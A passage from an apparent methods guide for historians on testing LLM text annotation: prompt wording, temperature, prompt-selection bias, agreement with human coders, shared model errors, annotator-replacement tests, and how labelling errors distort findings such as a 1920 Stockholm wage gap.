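Hiltmann and colleagues also removed and added parts of their prompt. With no historical context, the German prompt had an F1 of 0.81. A general instruction to act as an expert in historical texts raised this to 0.85, and adding details about the guidebook gave 0.84. Once the prompt was complete, the language of the instructions made little difference, with scores of 0.88 in English and 0.87 in German. *CzechTopic* likewise found no measurable difference between Czech and English instructions.

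Some changes to the layout appeared to help as much as the historical context did. Adding headings to the version of the prompt with details about the guidebook raised F1 from 0.84 to 0.88 and reduced the standard deviation between pages from 0.19 to 0.08. If the model had scored zero on just one of the 25 pages when the prompt had no headings, that would account for almost all of the change in both figures, so the headings may have prevented one failed answer without improving the other 24. Repeating the instructions, or offering rewards and threatening punishments, made almost no difference.

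A prompt change that is harmless for most models can make one perform much worse. With long Swedish instructions and one example, LLaMA 70B had an F1 of 99% on the greetings in Swedish petitions and 84% on the requests. With the English version of the same instructions, it scored 70% and 51%, and its recall on the greetings fell to 60%. The other five models showed no comparable drop. LLaMA 70B had found almost every greeting with a short English prompt, so the problem was probably how it carried out the longer instructions. Reading a few of its answers would have revealed this.

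Researchers can also save money by putting several texts in one prompt. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues tested this in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), using the tweets that Gilardi and colleagues had used. For six of eight models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt stayed within two percentage points of accuracy with one. With 250 or more tweets per prompt, two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points. Tweets are much shorter than pamphlet paragraphs, so a historian would need to repeat the test with longer texts.

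### Crossing the choices

Varying one factor at a time can mislead when its effect depends on another factor. If including examples in the prompt helps one model and harms another, a conclusion drawn from either model alone will be wrong for the other. A crossed design tests each combination of prompt and model.

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested models, model sizes, examples and prompt styles on four political tasks. The models classified sentences, newspaper excerpts and whole speeches, so the tasks are closer in form to coding pamphlets than the span tests are. The texts are modern, however, and the New Zealand parliamentary speeches, for example, date from 1987 to 2002. The researchers took the instructions and examples from the codebooks for human coders and did not alter them after seeing results.

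A different model came first on each task. Llama 3.1 was best at rating how far speakers in European Union negotiations approved of a proposal, and DeepSeek R1 was best at judging whether economic news was good or bad. Qwen 3 was best at rating "psychological distance", or how near or remote a sentence makes the effects of climate change seem. GPT OSS was best at identifying the topics of the New Zealand speeches. Averaged over the tasks, the best and worst of the six models differed by more than 0.15 in F1.

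Model size was a poor guide to quality. GPT OSS, the smallest of the six by total parameters, tied with Qwen 3 for the highest average. Within the DeepSeek R1 family, the version with eight billion parameters did better than the one with 70 billion. When McLaren and colleagues investigated this odd result, they discovered that it arose because the developer had built the two versions from different base models, despite their shared name.

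Examples, too, had opposite effects. They raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05 but lowered the averages of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two best models without examples, by about 0.04 and 0.03. The prompt styles were just as erratic. One told the model that it was "an expert political scientist and data annotator", and another had it reason step by step before answering. Averaged over the models, neither style did much. The averages conceal some very large changes:

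| Change to the prompt | Model and task | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding examples | DeepSeek R1, psychological distance | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Adding the expert role | Llama 3.1, psychological distance | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1, psychological distance | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1, economic news | 0.71 | 0.47 |

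Three of the four come from the same task, and its F1 is calculated from few cases. Only about 112 of its 1,037 sentences mention environmental effects. About 45 of those describe specific effects, and only these are classified as near or remote. The models also ran at their default settings, which introduce some randomness. Chance could therefore explain a change of 0.03 or 0.04 on such a task, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.57 to 0.23.

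All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. Current models may be less sensitive to wording. The finding that no setting is best everywhere is more reliable than any individual ranking. It agrees with the linguistic tests, in which a small model came close to the leader on eighteenth-century letters but did badly on Old English nouns. Researchers can reasonably use a general leaderboard to shortlist models, but it gives them little basis for choosing among them.

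*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step reasoning, which seems suited to difficult interpretation, on 1,000 texts from finance, law and biomedicine that specialists had labelled. Four models received the annotation guidelines with or without the added words "Let's think step by step". Adding these words lowered every model's average accuracy, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. On single tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 3.5.

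A loss of 1.7 points is only 17 texts in 1,000, so the experiment is better evidence that the instruction doesn't help than that it does harm. Tseng and colleagues also tested two models trained to reason before they answer. These were usually a little more accurate than the best ordinary model, but the difference was rarely statistically significant. When several models exchanged labels and arguments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the reasoning models, seldom changed its first answer, even when it was wrong.

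Many newer models reason by default, so telling them to reason may add nothing. Reasoning also can't supply a missing fact. A model that does not connect Forde's *Utinam viveres* with the statue of Brutus could reason carefully at length and still miss the irony.

### Running the same prompt twice

Even with the model and the prompt fixed, the labels can change from one run to the next. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks one. At temperature 1 it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most probable word, and at 0 the model should always pick it. For a one-word answer of "yes" or "no", if p is the probability of "yes" at temperature 1, the probability at temperature T is:

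> p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the example of a label with a probability of 0.55, which is close to a coin toss. The formula shows what happens to such a label as the temperature falls:

| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
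| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At temperature 0, a model that only slightly prefers "yes" will answer "yes" on every run. If the expert's label is "no", its answers will be perfectly consistent but wrong. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) measured consistency at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, arguing that agreement between runs at 0 can't distinguish a clear case from a doubtful one.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models coded German survey responses twice at that setting. One returned the same labels both times, and the other two had agreement above 0.93 between runs. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives two causes of this variation in models that run on a company's servers. The servers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the arithmetic.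 Some models also send each piece of text through only some of their components, and which components they use can also vary. Some models do not allow temperature 0 at all, and Pipal and colleagues could run two of their eight models only at temperature 1.

These small differences can affect a comparison of prompts. Zhang and Colavizza ran every experiment three times at temperature 0. For one collection of English newspapers, the 95% confidence interval for the zero-shot F1 was 0.56 to 0.68. An interval based on only three runs is bound to be wide, but a difference of 0.02 between two prompts run once each is still weak evidence that one is better.

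The most repeatable model is not necessarily the most accurate. Tichý and colleagues tested three models at six temperatures on 115 uses of the word "like" in conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels in every run at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, but its labels were less accurate than those of GLM-5.1, whose agreement between runs was lower, with a kappa of about 0.9. DeepSeek V4 Pro became slightly more accurate as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, but failed entirely at 1.5, mostly because it no longer produced answers in the required format. The providers' default settings all gave stable results, so a historian gains little by searching for a perfect temperature.

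Examples can increase repeatability much more than accuracy. van Dalfsen, Karsdorp and colleagues (2024), in *Direct and Indirect Annotation with Generative AI*, had GPT-4o find and label words for animals and plants in Dutch texts from the 1750s. They ran each prompt five times and compared the results with the labels of two experts, using an F1 that ignored words without a label:

| Comparison | Without examples | With examples |
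|---|---|---|
| The model with itself | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| The model with the experts | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.60 |

The two experts' labels had an F1 of 0.83 against each other. A researcher who measured only the model's agreement with itself would have thought that examples had nearly solved the problem.

Disagreement between runs can still help identify texts that human coders would disagree on. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times at temperature 1 on texts from 14 political studies. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that the human coders had disagreed on, but on only 11% of those they had agreed on. Two other models showed the same pattern. The remaining four were no more likely to change their labels on texts that the coders had disagreed on, so a historian would have to check whether the pattern holds for the chosen model.

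Fang and colleagues recommend running a prompt several times and taking the most common label. This reduces random variation, but it also favours the model's most probable label, even when that label is wrong. If the model has a 0.9 probability of choosing the wrong label, a majority of five runs will be wrong about 99% of the time. The measured benefits are small. Voting over three runs at temperature 0 raised the best F1 scores for historical names by an average of 0.002. In the study by Tseng and colleagues, two models were 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points more accurate with a vote over five reasoned answers than with one direct answer. For most historical projects, the money for repeated runs would be better spent on more expert labels.

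### Why the best prompt needs a second test

A researcher who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score will usually overestimate how good it is. Each score is partly luck, and picking the highest favours prompts whose scores were raised by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

In the earlier example, 40 of the 500 paragraphs are ironic. If a historian wrote 20 prompts that would each find 60% of ironic paragraphs in the long run, some would find more than 24 of these 40 and some fewer. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would on average find about 30, for a recall of 0.74. Prompts tend to miss the same difficult paragraphs, so the real inflation in recall would be smaller, but the top-scoring prompt would still be no better than the others in the long run.

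*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) measured this effect with 36 prompts. It scored each prompt by a model's balanced accuracy (the share of cases it gets right in each category, averaged across categories) on the group of texts where the model did worst. On a collection of online comments, the best prompt beat the original by 0.019, less than the 0.027 gain that chance alone would give the best of 36 prompts. On another collection, the best gain was 2.7 times what chance would produce, so searching for a better prompt can sometimes help.

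Small test sets make the problem worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a program that searches for good prompts tested its candidates on 16 items, and six to nine candidates tied for the top score. The program kept the first of the tied prompts. On a question-classification task, choosing prompts with a larger test set raised the true improvement from 5.8 to 11.4 percentage points and cut the exaggeration of that improvement from 5.5 points to 0.7.

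Two prompts can also tie on a small sample even though one is more accurate. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 texts right, but on 120 new texts, one got ten more right than the other.

The remedy is to score the chosen prompt again on texts that were not used to choose it. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) did this for 17 prompts that a program had revised. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the texts used for revision and 5.2 on new texts. A researcher who reported only the first figure would have overstated the improvement by about half.

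The same applies to choosing a model, a temperature or a set of examples, and to rewriting a codebook after reading the model's mistakes. McLaren and colleagues recommend dividing the expert labels into three parts, one to supply examples, one to compare versions and one to test the final choice. With a rare category, this leaves few cases for the final test, about 13 if 40 ironic paragraphs are split evenly. They also suggest an option that needs fewer labels, which is to give the model the human coders' instructions unchanged. A historian who also fixes the model and settings in advance has made no selection, and can use all 40 paragraphs to measure recall.

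## Comparisons with several human annotators

The experiments on prompts and models all treat the expert labels as fixed. When each text has only one expert label, a low score may mean either that the model classifies texts poorly or that careful readers disagree about the category.

### What a second and third reader add

If two historians label the same texts, researchers can compare the agreement between the model and a human with the agreement between the two humans. Suppose that each historian decides whether a label applies to each text and gets one text in ten wrong, at random. Both will be right on 81% of the texts and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. With a third such historian, researchers can also use the majority label, which would be right on 97% of the texts.

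| Comparison | Same label | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Two historians | 82% | 0.64 |
| A model as accurate as a historian, with one historian | 82% | 0.64 |
| The same model, with the majority of three historians | 88% | 0.76 |
| A perfect model, with one historian | 90% | 0.80 |
| A perfect model, with the majority | 97% | 0.94 |

Even a perfect model agrees with a single historian on only 90% of the texts, because the historian mislabels the rest. A model can score higher only by repeating some of the historian's mistakes.

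The table also shows that a model exactly as accurate as a historian appears to be better (88% against 82%) if researchers compare the model with the majority label but compare the historians only with each other. It is fairer to set aside one historian at a time and compare both that historian and the model with the others.

### Offensive words in Dutch newspapers

Zhao and colleagues had labels from 19 experts and 329 crowd workers for 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941. Each excerpt contains one of 88 words that may be offensive today. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B without examples, using eight prompts. These contained the annotators' original guidelines or a simplified version, in Dutch or English, with or without a request for an explanation. The table gives some of the results:

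| Labels from | Share labelled offensive | Accuracy | Alpha with all annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the human annotators | about 24% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, original English guidelines, with explanation | 30% | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3, the same prompt | 37% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3, original Dutch guidelines, label only | 57% | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, simplified Dutch guidelines, label only | 17% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

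Alpha was 0.51 among the crowd workers and 0.58 among the experts. With the best prompt, each model therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as another crowd worker would have.

The models look less reliable when judged by accuracy. Averaged over the eight prompts, GPT-4o matched the majority label on 78% of the excerpts and Llama 3 on 77%, while a rule that labelled every word inoffensive would match it on about 76%.

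Llama 3 labelled far too many words offensive with the original Dutch guidelines and too few with the simplified ones. A historian using it to count offensive language would have found more than three times as much with the original guidelines as with the simplified ones. GPT-4o labelled too many words offensive with all eight prompts.

Both models had an alpha of 0.65 with the experts alone, higher than the experts' 0.58 with one another. This can happen if the models were more consistent than the individual experts, as the perfect model in the first table is. But the margin of error was 0.06, three times that of the comparison with all annotators, so the experts had probably labelled only a small part of the collection. The result is stronger evidence that the models came close to the experts than that they surpassed them.

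All the human annotators agreed on 1,254 of the excerpts. GPT-4o contradicted them on about 100 of these and Llama 3 on about 150, and alpha with all annotators was only 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Llama 3. Alpha with the experts rose to 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.99 for Llama 3, which would suggest almost perfect labelling of clear cases. Since the experts and crowd workers gave these excerpts the same labels, the expert figures are probably higher because they cover only the few excerpts that experts had read.

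Selecting unanimous excerpts makes a model look more reliable, because it removes the texts that are hard to label. The right benchmark on these excerpts is a human alpha of 1, rather than 0.58 or 0.51, since the researchers chose them for their perfect agreement. A historian with a million unlabelled excerpts also cannot pick out the ones on which people would agree. People disagreed on 40% of the excerpts in this collection, and on those GPT-4o matched the majority only about 72% of the time and Llama 3 about 66%.

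With the best prompt, GPT-4o labelled 44 of the 88 words offensive more often than the human majority did, and 11 words less often. For Llama 3, the figures were 52 and 13. Both models were especially likely to apply this label to old names for colonized peoples and words for religious or social groups. The human majority considered "eskimo" offensive in 16 of 24 excerpts, while both models labelled it offensive in all 24. The models apparently relied on the word more than on what it referred to, as they also often labelled "primitief" (primitive) offensive when it described the condition of a plantation, and "koppensneller" (headhunter) when it was the name of a knife.

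The opposite problem arose with figurative uses. A majority of annotators considered "lilliputter" offensive in all 18 excerpts, while one model agreed on 11 and the other on one. In two excerpts that Zhao and colleagues examined, the newspaper used the word to describe a small institution and people standing next to the tower of Pisa.

Some of the apparent misses may be mistakes in the human labels. "Marron" can refer to people who escaped from slavery, but in some excerpts it meant "brown", and "homo" sometimes meant "human". The annotators labelled such uses offensive more often than the models did. Zhao and colleagues treat this partly as a weakness of the models, but they also suggest that the annotators may not have known the older meanings. If so, the annotators read a modern meaning into an old text. Even hundreds of crowd workers can't correct a mistake that most of them make, but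 a specialist in the Dutch of the period could.

Running a model many times is no substitute for using several human annotators. At temperature 1, both models nearly always gave an excerpt the same label each time, including many excerpts on which the human annotators disagreed.

### Political texts that divide their readers

Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students, compared their own labels with those of 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. For each of the 14 political science tasks, the students and the models labelled the same 100 randomly chosen texts with the same codebook. Several tasks use historical sources, including American advisers' papers from Cold War crises and medieval Christian and Islamic books of advice for rulers.

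The student coders had to decide whether passages from the medieval books, in translation, were about the art of ruling. They agreed on 75% of the passages, with an alpha of 0.36. Their agreement was lowest for emotive language in parliamentary speeches, at 53% of the texts, with an alpha of −0.02, slightly below chance level. A model's poor results in finding emotion in speeches may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

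The researchers divided the tasks into two groups of seven by how well the students agreed:

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between students and models, except Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one student when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' agreement with one student when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

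On the harder tasks, all the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with the students slightly more than the students agreed with each other, perhaps because the models applied the codebook more consistently.

When two students disagreed about a text, the models' agreement with the third student fell to about 65%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Two models chosen at random gave different labels to about 25% of the texts on which the students disagreed, compared with about 8% of those on which all three agreed.

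Specialists also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with doctorates, two who worked on climate and security and three who worked on the World Bank. Each labelled 20 texts in their own field, ten on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% on the second ten, the same rates as the doctoral students. The test covers only 40 texts, but it is good evidence that disagreement between models can identify texts that specialists find hard.

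One task tested whether a better codebook would help. Student coders had to decide whether advisers in a Cold War crisis were discussing the adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was only 0.27. They then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. When they relabelled the texts, their alpha rose to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students, but two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

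### Whether human labels deserve priority

Nakamura and colleagues use these results to argue against treating human labels as the truth. Their argument has four premises:

1. The meaning of a text depends on its readers, so a mismatch with a human label doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong.
2. Recent models agree with careful humans about as well as the humans agree with one another.
3. Models, students and specialists tend to disagree about the same texts.
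4. A clearer codebook reduces disagreement among humans and between humans and capable models, so unclear texts and rules must cause much of it.

They conclude that a human label should not automatically take priority over a model's, and that there is "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding on annotation quality alone".

The first premise is sound, because human labels can be wrong. Experts have labelled the Old English word for "feet" as a vessel, and crowd workers may have taken "brown" for an insult. Karjus also points out that even a label that several people agree on is a combination of their judgements, not a direct measure of the truth.

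One objection to the second premise is that the students were untrained, did not discuss difficult cases, and drew up their codebooks from descriptions in published articles. Nakamura and colleagues accept that they have not shown how models compare with a trained team.

They tested whether the students were an unusually weak benchmark. In three of the studies, the students disagreed with the original coders no more than they disagreed with each other. The tests also used texts from three further studies with detailed codebooks that other researchers had written. For nostalgia in political texts, the original coders agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.56, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them at 0.54. On a 12-category scheme for political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the students reached only 0.46. These checks make it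 much less likely that careless coding explains the main result.

A more serious problem for historians is that the coders could use only the text and the codebook. This made the comparison with the models fair, but it also excluded most of what a historian would contribute. The evidence for reading Hopkins as angry is in the rest of his pamphlet, and the evidence for irony in Forde's letter is a line in Suetonius. Another reader can check both. A label backed by such evidence deserves priority over one without it, whether a person or a model assigned the label.

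The third premise is true, but it explains only some of the disagreement between models and students. Models are more likely to disagree with a human about texts that divide other humans, but such texts are fairly uncommon. The published agreement rates imply that roughly two thirds of the disagreements between models and students were about texts on which the other two students agreed. In some of these cases the third student was probably wrong. Ambiguity that all readers share doesn't explain the rest well.

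The evidence for the fourth premise comes from one task. The students wrote the new codebook themselves and then relabelled texts they had already seen, so part of their gain may have come from practice. The models had no practice, but most of the recent ones also improved, which suggests that the new wording itself helped. However, better agreement doesn't show that the labels are more valid.

Equal rates of agreement are also not enough to support the conclusion, because two coders can agree equally well with a third and make very different errors. Suppose half the texts in a collection are royalist, and half the texts on each side are angry. Two historians each mislabel one text in ten at random, so they agree on 82% of the texts, and both label 50% of each side's texts angry. A model also mislabels one text in ten, but all its errors are calm royalist texts that it labels angry. It too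 agrees with each historian on 82% of the texts, yet it labels 70% of the royalist texts angry.

Goodall and colleagues report that the human coders in the ethnographic study erred mostly by missing features that were present, while most models reported too many features that were absent.

The argument therefore gives researchers good reason to reread the text before counting a mismatch as the model's error. The argument is most convincing when the text and the codebook contain everything a coder needs, and much weaker for historical categories that depend on knowledge of the author, the period or the rest of the source.

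### Errors that models share

Agreement among several models is much weaker evidence that a label is correct if the models tend to make the same mistakes. If five models are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all fail on the same texts.

Questions with known answers are the best way to measure whether models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve.

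In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote could not be used to identify which one.

Those two tests used questions with several possible answers. With a yes-or-no label, two models that are wrong about the same text must give the same answer, so a test needs to measure how often they are wrong about the same texts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It compared three models' forecasts and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation may not be the same size when models annotate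 historical texts.

In one clear historical example, however, all six models that scored German weather reports drifted towards warmth as the reports became more recent. The drift appeared in the comparison with the historians' scores, and a researcher who compared the models only with one another could easily have missed it.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people first code a small random sample, then concentrate on texts about which the models disagree. The second step is an efficient way to find unclear rules in a codebook, but it will never select a text that all the models get wrong in the same way. The random sample therefore has to be large enough to reveal such errors.

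The ethnographic study seems to contradict the evidence of shared errors. On features such as singing in unison, the models' average kappa with one another was only 0.23, compared with 0.57 for the human coders. Goodall and colleagues infer that different models interpret unclear descriptions differently, which would also make a majority vote less useful.

The choice of models may explain much of this. Two of the seven were very small, and one of those reported almost every feature as present. A third model never received the descriptions. If the average covers every pair of models, 15 of the 21 pairs include at least one of these three. The average could therefore have been 0.23 even if the other four models agreed with each other as well as the humans did. This makes the result weak evidence about how much good models differ, but better evidence that models don't match human coders on everything,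 since even the best one fell short on singing.

Human annotators also make the same errors as one another. Celli and Spathoulas (2025), in *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, asked three models and three Italian students without historical training to label 106 short descriptions of decades in the history of states such as Rome, China and Mexico. In one trial they chose among five phases from a theory about the rise and decline of societies, and in another, with three different students, among three phases of an economic cycle.

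| Fleiss' kappa | Three models | Three students |
|---|---|---|
| Five phases | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Three phases | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Five phases, with a typical sequence supplied | 0.27 | 0.26 |

For the last row, the annotators were told to start from a standard sequence of phases and change it where necessary. The students' agreement rose sharply, but they did not necessarily understand the descriptions better, because annotators who start from the same sequence agree wherever they leave it unchanged.

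The theory classifies the 1960s in China as a decade of growth, because a new culture was creating social cohesion. All six students labelled it a crisis or a decline, as did Gemini 1.5 Flash, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose growth or rise. Celli and Spathoulas attribute the students' labels to a shared Eurocentric bias. But the description mentions political chaos, economic decline and millions of people purged, so "crisis" is a reasonable reading. The students' agreement therefore doesn't show whether they were all wrong or the reference label was doubtful.

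### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Agreement figures leave researchers to decide for themselves whether a model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three people who label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 texts. It works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside, for example A. For each text, count how many of the other annotators chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as A.
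2. Calculate the share of texts on which the model matches the others at least as well as A does, and the share on which A matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Subtract a margin from A's share, because a model is cheaper than a person. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly larger than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and apply a correction for carrying out several tests.
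5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. With three annotators, it has to win against two.

Suppose that historians A, B and C label 100 paragraphs, and the model and A are compared on how well each matches B and C. The model matches them better on 12 paragraphs, A matches them better on 18, and the other 70 are ties. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.82 and A's is 0.88. With a margin of 0.20, the model wins, with a p-value of about 0.006. With a margin of 0.10, it doesn't win, because the p-value is about 0.23.

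The margin therefore decides the result, and the model can win even though A did better. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.10 for crowd workers. They set it highest for experts because experts cost more and are more reliable, but this gives a model the most room for error when it replaces the best annotators. A historian who cares more about accuracy than cost should choose a smaller margin and explain the choice before seeing the results. With a margin of 0.10, the test usually needs 100 to 150 texts.

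Rare categories cause a worse problem. If the three historians agree perfectly and label eight of the 100 paragraphs ironic, a rule that labels no paragraph ironic ties with each historian on 92 paragraphs and loses on eight. With a margin of 0.20, the rule passes the test.

Calderon and colleagues saw a similar result in ratings of how consistent summaries were with their sources, where 89% of the human scores were the maximum. A weak model passed. It gave the maximum about as often as the humans did, but its scores had almost no correlation with theirs. The researchers offer a correction that gives each category equal weight. In the irony example, this lowers the rule's share to 0.50, and the rule fails. But the eight ironic paragraphs then carry half the weight, which reduces the effective sample size from 100 paragraphs to about 29. A historian studying a rare category needs both this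 correction and a larger sample.

In experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. None of the datasets was historical. Results also varied widely between questions. For replies to queer teenagers asking for support, every model passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but on four of the other nine questions no model passed. Researchers should therefore test each category separately.

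Many annotation projects can't use this test because they divide the texts among their coders, as the Dutch newspaper project did. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs at least three human labels per text, but the same people don't have to label every text. The test repeatedly resamples the texts, draws a group of human labels for each one and replaces one of those labels with the model's. It then compares the alpha of the human labels with the alpha of the mixed labels. By default, the model passes if the test shows that replacing a human label increases disagreement by less than 10%. If the humans have an alpha of 0.58, their disagreement is 0.42, so the alpha of the mixed labels could fall to about 0.54.

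This version also correctly fails the rule that never finds irony. If that rule replaces one of three historians who agree perfectly, alpha falls from 1 to 0.47.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations. Counting the best of several prompts for each combination raised this to 47%, though this method partly favours prompts that did well by chance. They recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the annotators share hardly any judgement for the model to preserve. The students' labels for emotive language in parliament fall below this threshold.

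Passing either test means that the model can stand in for a typical member of that group of annotators, not that its labels are right. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, the best possible model always predicts the majority label. If two of three historians missed the allusion in Forde's *Utinam viveres*, a model that recognized it would only tie with all three on that passage, while a model that also missed it would beat the historian who noticed it.

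Historical projects often have one specialist and several assistants. Calderon and colleagues suggest treating the specialist's labels as the reference and testing whether the model's labels are closer to them than each assistant's are. This helps researchers decide whether to give the remaining texts to the model or to the assistants. But a model can pass just because the assistants label poorly, so researchers should also report how often the assistants agreed with the specialist and what training they had.

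## How labelling errors change historical findings

A model can agree closely with an expert and still lead a historian to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a historian has 1,000 texts from 1650 and 1,000 from 1850, and a theme appears in 100 texts from each year. The model never reports the theme where it is absent, but it finds only 60 of the cases from 1650 and 90 of those from 1850, perhaps because the later language is closer to its training data. A historian relying on these labels would wrongly conclude that the theme had become more common.

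| | 1650 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the theme | 100 | 100 |
| Cases the model finds | 60 | 90 |
| Share the historian measures | 6% | 9% |

The theme seems to have grown by half. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the growth doesn't look like chance. With 10,000 texts from each year, the p-value would be far smaller, because more texts reduce random variation but not the model's error.

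The usual scores do not show that recall differs between the early and late years. Over all 2,000 texts, accuracy is 0.975, precision is 1, F1 is 0.86 and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.84, above the 0.80 threshold. Calculating recall for each year would help, but a validation sample of 200 texts per year would contain only about 20 cases per year. If the model found 12 of the early cases and 18 of the late ones, the difference could still be due to chance.

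Errors do less damage when they are equally common in both periods. The share that a model measures depends on its recall and on its false alarm rate, which is the share of texts without the theme that it labels as having it:

> Measured share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

In the irony example, recall was 0.60 and the false alarm rate was 36/460, or 0.078. If these rates were the same in every period, the model would shrink every difference between periods to about half its size (0.60 − 0.078 = 0.52). A doubling of irony from 8% to 16% of paragraphs would look like a rise from 12% to 16%, so the historian would underestimate the change but get its direction right.

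When the model's error rates differ between periods, it can even get the direction of a trend wrong. If the theme had fallen from 12% of texts in 1650 to 10% in 1850, the model in the first example would show a rise from 7.2% to 9%, despite an accuracy of 97%.

Labelling errors can be correlated with any variable in the analysis, such as an author's party, the genre of a text or the quality of the printing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* cites a general result that, when they are, a regression on the model's labels will not converge on the true value, however small the average error. Johansen and colleagues expect errors in historical work to vary with period, language, region and the complexity of the text. Variation by period was measured in the German weather reports, where the models' errors drifted towards warmth over the centuries.

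### The wage gap in Stockholm

Johansen and colleagues measured this kind of distortion in a case where they knew the truth. They took the incomes, names and recorded genders of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920, hid the genders, and predicted them from first names. They used a simple name classifier, not a language model, which had learned from 2,000 people in the Danish and Swedish censuses of 1880 how often each name belonged to a woman or a man.

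The classifier correctly labelled 81% of the 6,243 taxpayers in the test, but it mislabelled women far more often than men. It labelled 1,129 of 3,439 women as men, but only 57 of 2,804 men as women. One likely reason is that it labelled a person female only when that was the more probable answer, so when a name was missing from the census lists and gave no evidence either way, it labelled the person male.

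With so many women counted as men, the average income of the supposed men fell and the wage gap looked smaller than it was. The table gives the gap in log points (the difference in the logarithm of income) and what it means for a typical woman's income:

| Data used | Gap | 95% confidence interval | Women's income relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gender of all 3,271 | −0.822 | −0.871 to −0.774 | 44% |
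| Predicted gender of all 3,271 | −0.713 | −0.767 to −0.658 | 49% |
| True gender of 326 chosen at random | −0.760 | −0.908 to −0.612 | 47% |
| Predicted gender, corrected with the 326 | −0.814 | −0.909 to −0.719 | 44% |

The predictions understated the gap by 0.109 log points, or 13%, and their confidence interval excludes the true value. Such an interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the labels.

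Purely random mistakes at those error rates would have shrunk the gap further, to 0.67 or less. The misclassified women therefore probably earned more than other women. Nobody could have learned this from a confusion matrix, so the researchers could not have worked out the size of the bias from the error rates alone.

The classifier was not especially good, although Johansen and colleagues present the case as a warning about accurate models. Its kappa was 0.63, too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. The 1650 and 1850 example is more worrying because almost any reviewer would accept its scores.

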